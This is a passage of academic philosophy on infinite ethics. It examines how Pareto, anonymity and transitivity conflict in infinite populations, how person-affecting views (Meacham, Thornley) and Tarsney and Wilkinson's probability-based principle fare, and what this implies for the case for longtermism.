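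We can even make the island worse, with good conditions in every fourth period instead of every second, and still choose an order that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. This change is an improvement by Pareto over persons but a change for the worse on Jonsson's view.

Jonsson thinks these cases count against Pareto. If the island's conditions stay the same, it seems odd that the order in which we thaw the embryos should matter, particularly to people who object to giving moral weight to order. But Jonsson's view has to treat the gain to the person from e₁ as worth nothing, even though nobody loses.

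The theory also has a more practical difficulty, because it assumes one birth at each of a fixed series of times. Jonsson admits that even futures in which people are born a second earlier, or two at a time, call for a "more fluid" concept. The difficulty is greater in the scenarios that would make our causal future infinite. If our choices change when and where random fluctuations produce minds, the futures we are comparing have no common series of birth times, and we have no obvious way to say which person in one corresponds to which person in the other.

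### Accepting that the options are equally good

If we keep anonymity and transitivity and give up Pareto over persons, A, B and C are all equally good. Any two options that leave infinitely many people at each level of welfare are also equally good. Bostrom calls this threat "paralysis", because what we do would then never matter morally.

*Every History*, by Knutzen, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a particular way of adding up welfare. Knutzen argues that if space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, every finite history that the laws of physics allow takes place somewhere. Some of those histories match ours up to the moment of a choice and then diverge. Suppose you can help someone called Ayumi. Elsewhere, near-copies of you face the same choice, and perhaps two thirds of them help. That proportion depends on physical laws, and your decision changes neither it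 nor which histories occur. So you make a difference locally, but you don't change the moral quality of the world as a whole.

This last step seems to need something like anonymity. If you help, Ayumi is better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto over persons the whole world is better. We can call the world unchanged only if we look at the overall pattern of histories and ignore who is in which one. Knutzen grants that Pareto may explain why helping is best, but asks why someone who cares only about value across the whole universe should mind which of these histories they are in.

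Knutzen thinks that we still have reason to help Ayumi, but that principles about promoting value must apply only "around here". That limit is hard to explain if ethics gives our own location no special weight. It is easier to explain on other theories, such as those on which we help people out of respect for them and not to improve the world.

If we limit our concern in this way, we have to give up the belief that our actions matter from an impartial standpoint, and we may still face Tarsney's problem. Knutzen allows "around here" to include everything we can affect. If that region contains infinitely many beings, we still have to compare infinite populations with no one in common, and the same cycle arises. Knutzen avoids this by considering only finite local histories.

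### Giving up transitivity

Without transitivity we can accept every comparison in the cycle, but the comparisons are much less useful for making choices.

Suppose only A and B are available. They are equally good, so we may choose either. If C becomes available too, we should no longer choose A, because C is better than A, but we may still choose B, because neither A nor C is better than B. This violates the usual rule that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

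A series of choices can also leave us worse off. Suppose we start with C, exchange it for B, which is equally good, and then exchange B for A, which is as good as B. Together, the two exchanges take a unit of welfare from p₁ and benefit nobody. We could refuse the second exchange, but only by remembering that we once had C, since A and B are equally good by themselves.

We also lose the usual method for choosing under uncertainty, which gives each outcome a number and weights that number by the outcome's probability. The method doesn't work here because C's number can't be higher than A's if both are equal to B's.

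Askell considers and rejects giving up transitivity to keep all worlds comparable. Incomparability causes similar trouble for decisions under uncertainty, but Askell thinks there is some independent reason to believe that such worlds are incomparable and none to believe that their ranking is cyclic.

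## What follows for person-affecting views and longtermism

### Counting only people who exist either way

Most of the responses so far assume that everyone's welfare counts, whoever they turn out to be, but many person-affecting views reject this. As Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, these views typically treat some people as "extra" and hold that their welfare doesn't matter in the same way as other people's. On one such view, necessitarianism, the extra people are those whose existence depends on our choice. A narrow version of this view counts someone as existing "either way" only if that very person exists under every option. Suppose we can create either a healthy child with welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy child with welfare 1. The narrow view permits either choice, because both children are extra.

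In the cycle, no one exists in both A and B, or in both B and C, so a narrow necessitarian may choose either option in each of those choices. In the choice between A and C, the same people exist either way and only p₁'s welfare differs, so C is better. These verdicts have the same pattern as the cycle, but they don't contradict each other, because the view ranks options only within a particular choice, by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist whatever we do. If only finitely many of those people gain or lose, the sums are finite, so the ranking within that choice can't be circular.

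The result is odd when all three options are available. Nobody exists in all three, so we may choose A, even though C contains the same people and one of them would be better off in C. This would be an objection to A if B were not available.

The requirement of finite numbers seems easy to meet. The people who exist whatever we do include the about eight billion alive today and perhaps infinitely many others in parts of the universe that we can't affect. The requirement would fail if infinitely many future people would exist whichever option we chose, and our choice helped infinitely many of them and harmed infinitely many others among them. Adding up the gains and losses would then give no answer.

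The main problem for narrow person-affecting views arises in the endless version of Depletion. If no one lives in both futures, a narrow view permits depletion. If the first two people are already alive, the view requires it, because depletion gives each of them 3 instead of 2 and nobody else's losses count. The view still requires depletion if we reduce everyone else's welfare from 1 to 0.01.

Many philosophers add an exception for bad lives. Thornley imagines someone who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. This seems right, but it would be wrong if the welfare of extra people didn't count at all. On asymmetric views, the welfare of extra people therefore counts if their lives are bad, but not in the same way if their lives are good.

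This exception brings Tarsney's problem back. If we subtract 3 from every welfare level in A, B and C, the levels in A and B become −2, −1, −2, −1 and so on, while p₁ has −1 in C instead of −2. Every life is bad, so everyone counts in every choice. C is still better than A, and cross-population anonymity still implies that B is as good as each of them. A narrow view avoids this circle only if it also ignores future misery, or if the causal future contains finitely many bad lives.

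### Matching different people across outcomes

Wide views are meant to avoid the verdict on depletion by matching people in one outcome with different people in another. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, combines such a matching with the rule that we should choose an option that does the least total harm. An option harms someone to the extent that their welfare falls short of the highest level they, or their counterparts, have under any available option. Non-existence counts as 0.

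Meacham applies this to Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who can have a child now, with welfare 5, or wait and have a different child with welfare 10. Neither option harms anyone if we don't match the children, but if we do, having the child now does 5 units of harm, so the girl should wait.

The matching must meet four conditions:

- It is one-to-one.
- It matches people who already exist with people who have exactly the same history up to the choice.
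- It matches as many people as possible.
- No other matching that meets the first three conditions gives the option a lower total harm.

Meacham considers only finite populations, but the conditions at first seem to work well for infinite ones. Suppose nobody in either future of endless Depletion exists yet. We can match the first person under conservation with the third under depletion, the second with the fourth, and so on. Everyone in the conservation future then has a partner with welfare 1, so conservation does no harm. Under depletion, infinitely many people have welfare 1 and partners with welfare 2, so the harm is infinite and conservation is required.

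A small change to the example gives a much worse result. In one future, 999,999 people in every million have welfare 100 and the other has welfare 1. In a second future, everyone has welfare 1. If each future contained a million people, matching as many as possible would pair 999,999 people in the second future with someone at 100, so choosing the second future would do almost 99 million units of harm. But if both populations are infinite, the first future contains infinitely many people at welfare 1. We can match each person in the second future with a different one of them, so choosing the second future does no harm and is permissible.

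Many other matchings are possible here, with totals ranging from zero to infinity. Meacham's fourth condition selects a total of zero. The condition was meant mainly to stop any remaining freedom in the matching from affecting the verdict, but in infinite populations it can decide the verdict by itself.

Sometimes even the fourth condition fails to determine the amount of harm. Suppose everyone in one future has welfare 1, while the people in another have 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on. If we match the people in order, choosing the first future does 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 unit of harm. If we leave out the first person in the better future and start with the second, the total falls to 1/2, and if we leave out the first two, it falls to 1/4. For any matching, another gives less harm, so none meets the fourth condition. The theory therefore gives no verdict, although everyone in the second future is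 better off than everyone in the first.

Proponents of wide views must also decide how much actual identity matters. Meacham's conditions don't require us to match future people with themselves. If the people in A and C don't exist yet, we can match everyone in A with someone at the same level in C, and the gain to p₁ counts for nothing. On the wide views Thornley describes, we match people by identity first, then match those who remain. Choosing A then does 1 unit of harm when C is available, but we may still choose either option when the choice is between A and B or between B and C. Giving up transitivity leads to the same pattern of choices.

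Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* discusses infinite populations, though the rule there is to maximise utility rather than minimise harm. In one example, there are infinitely many babies, alternately rich (welfare 2) and poor (welfare −1), and stealing their candy lowers each baby's welfare by 1. If we compare each baby with itself, not stealing is better by 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If we instead compare each rich baby without the theft to a poor baby after it, and each poor baby to a rich one, the differences are 4, −2, 4, −2, …, and their sum depends on the order in which we add them.

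Meacham proposes using the pairing that best fits the facts about identity, or our ordinary judgements about who corresponds to whom. If several pairings fit equally well, we can rule out an option only if it fails under all of them. This works for the babies, who exist in both outcomes, but not when two infinite populations have no one in common. If we leave everyone unpaired, Meacham's rule compares each person's welfare with 0. The gains and losses in endless Depletion are then again both infinite, so the rule permits both options.

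### Comparing options under uncertainty

We rarely know which future people an act will bring into existence. Tarsney and Wilkinson show how this uncertainty can make options easier to compare, even when we can't compare their outcomes. Oxford University Press published their chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), two years after it appeared as a working paper.

Their principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences, compares prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Prospect P₁ is better than P₂ if

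Σ v × (P₁(V(l) = v) − P₂(V(l) = v)) > 0

where P₁(V(l) = v) is the probability that location l has value v under P₁. The sum covers every possible location and every level of value. If it is 0, the prospects are equally good. As with Sum of Differences, non-existence counts as 0 and the result must not depend on the order of addition.

Tarsney and Wilkinson give this example, in which each row has a probability of one half:

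| Prospect | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁, first outcome | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| P₁, second outcome | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| P₂, first outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| P₂, second outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

At l₁, value 2 is certain under P₁ and has a probability of one half under P₂, so the term is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The terms for l₂ and l₃ are 1 and −1. From l₄ onwards, each location has a one-half probability of value 1 under both prospects, so the remaining terms are 0. The sum is 1, so P₁ is better.

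The choice may still determine what happens at each of those later locations. For example, they might have value 1 under P₁ if a fair coin lands heads, and under P₂ if it lands tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two options then produce different values at infinitely many locations. We can ignore these differences because the choice doesn't change the probability of any value at any of those locations.

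The same reasoning applies to identities. Suppose one option produces population A if a fair coin lands heads and population B if it lands tails, while another option does the reverse. Each possible person has the same chance of existing at the same welfare level under both options, so every term is 0 and the options are equally good. This holds even if A and B themselves are incomparable, as Askell argues. If the first option also gives an existing person one more unit of welfare, that option is better.

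For the same reason, Tarsney and Wilkinson set aside the Boltzmann brains that our choices might unpredictably affect. If these are the only infinite effects of our choices, we only need to compare the finite effects we can predict.

The relevant probabilities are those our evidence supports. They must be exactly the same under both options for all but finitely many locations, or the differences must have a well-defined sum. Even a tiny difference can make the sum infinite or undefined if it is constant across infinitely many possible people. Tarsney may have already made a similar argument in the 2018 Stockholm talk, but the CV lists only its title.

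### Where uncertainty does not help

Other infinite effects are more predictable, such as a higher chance that our descendants will create new universes or simulate infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider several choices of this kind:

| What the choice changes | Welfare in the infinite population | Probabilities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a happy population exists | 1, 1, 1, 1… | 50% or 51% | 51% is better |
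| Whether a mixed population exists | 1, −1, 1, −1… | 50% or 51% | None |
| Who belongs to a mixed population | 1, −1, 1, −1… | 50% under both options | None |
| How equal a population is | 2, 6, 2, 6… or 3, 4, 3, 4… | 50% or 51% chance of the less equal one | None |

In the first case, the extra percentage point adds 0.01 for each of infinitely many people, so the sum is infinite. In the second, it adds 0.01 for every good life and subtracts 0.01 for every bad one, so the sum depends on the order in which the lives are counted, and the rule gives no verdict. This would be true even if only one life in a million were bad, because there would still be infinitely many bad lives.

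The third case is closest to Tarsney's original problem. The population is equally likely to exist under both options, but it would consist of entirely different people, so each possible person has a 50% chance of existing under one option and no chance under the other. The gains and losses are both infinite, and would be even if all the bad lives were replaced with good ones. The principle therefore doesn't imply that the two options are equal, the conclusion Tarsney and Wilkinson find tempting here.

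An ordinary decision could have this structure. If a couple conceive a child in March instead of June, the child will come from a different egg. Suppose that nobody could have had different parents, and that whichever child is born, the family has some chance of having infinitely many descendants. Each child would then have possible descendants who could not exist if the couple had the other child. Unlike the driver who waits at a crossing, the couple can predict that their choice makes one set of possible people more likely to exist and the other less likely.

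Some gaps are easier to fill. Suppose an infinite population has a 10% chance of existing under both options. Under the first, there is a 5% chance that everyone has welfare 1 and a 5% chance that everyone has welfare 2. Under the second, these chances are 4.9% and 5.1%. The second option is clearly better, but the original principle doesn't rank the two, because it counts the lost chances of welfare 1 separately from the gained chances of welfare 2. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring welfare from a baseline of 1 instead of 0, which leaves only the gains, and their sum is infinite. This adjustment doesn't resolve the last three cases in the table.

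A principle that used people's positions in space and time might settle more of these cases, but it would face the conflict with Pareto over persons that Ordeal illustrates. Tarsney and Wilkinson also cite a mathematical result that limits any such attempt. If an ordering of infinite outcomes satisfies Finite Anonymity, and ranks one outcome above another with the same locations whenever every location has more value in the first, then it either leaves some outcomes unranked or has no explicit, finite description. One could get a complete ordering by classing every infinite set of locations as "large" or "small" and favouring benefits to the large sets, but they doubt that anything could justify one such division over the countless alternatives.

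### The case for longtermism

Longtermism is the thesis that the value of our present options depends mainly on their effects on the far future. Thornley illustrates the case for longtermism with a choice between two donations of $4,500. One would probably save a child's life, while the other would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good lives, the second donation adds ten lives in expectation, so it seems better.

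Tarsney and Wilkinson test this argument assuming that we should add up value impartially and weight it by its probability. If we can predictably affect only finitely many locations, their principle lets us compare the donations as though the rest of the universe didn't exist, and the argument is unchanged.

If we can predictably affect infinitely many locations and still compare our options, the argument for longtermism probably becomes stronger. A slightly higher chance of an infinitely better future outweighs any finite benefit, and almost all such effects would lie in the far future. But this also makes the theory fanatical, because it would require us to let any finite number of people die for a tiny increase in the chance of an infinite happy civilisation.

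The argument fails if our options for influencing the far future are mostly incomparable, because we could then no longer say that reducing extinction risk improves the world's prospects. This problem is greatest for the choices longtermists care about most, since reducing extinction risk also changes the chance of an infinite civilisation, while choosing what to eat for breakfast may have no such predictable effect. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope the correct theory won't make incomparability very widespread, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet identified that theory.

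Even if the future is finite, we might still be unable to compare our options. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support a probability distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. If so, additive, impartial and risk-neutral views that rely on expected value alone imply that no real option is better than another.

Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four responses that would each weaken the case for longtermism: adopting a narrow person-affecting view, discounting future value, giving up impartial value as a guide to action, and ignoring very small probabilities. On a narrow person-affecting view, the ten expected lives from the second donation provide little or no reason to prefer it, because those people's existence depends on our choices. Thornley considers a more extreme case in which the present generation could guarantee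 a long and wonderful future by making its own lives barely worth living. Some person-affecting views permit this sacrifice without requiring it, and others forbid it.

Harm-minimising views can even favour an empty future. Meacham considers a choice between three people with welfare 1, 2 and 3, three people with 2 each, and nobody at all. Each populated future harms someone who could have had a better-off counterpart, while the empty future harms no one, so the view requires the empty one. Meacham notes that the same result follows if the same three people exist in both populated futures, so it doesn't depend on matching different people. With infinitely many people at each level, we can match everyone in the equal future with someone at 1 or 2 in the unequal one, so the equal future harms no one and becomes permissible.

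Tarsney and Wilkinson think all four escapes have greater drawbacks than the available ways of extending additive views to infinite worlds, and both lean towards keeping an additive view. Wilkinson also leans towards risk neutrality. Tarsney does not, but he expects the correct theory of risk to have similar practical implications.
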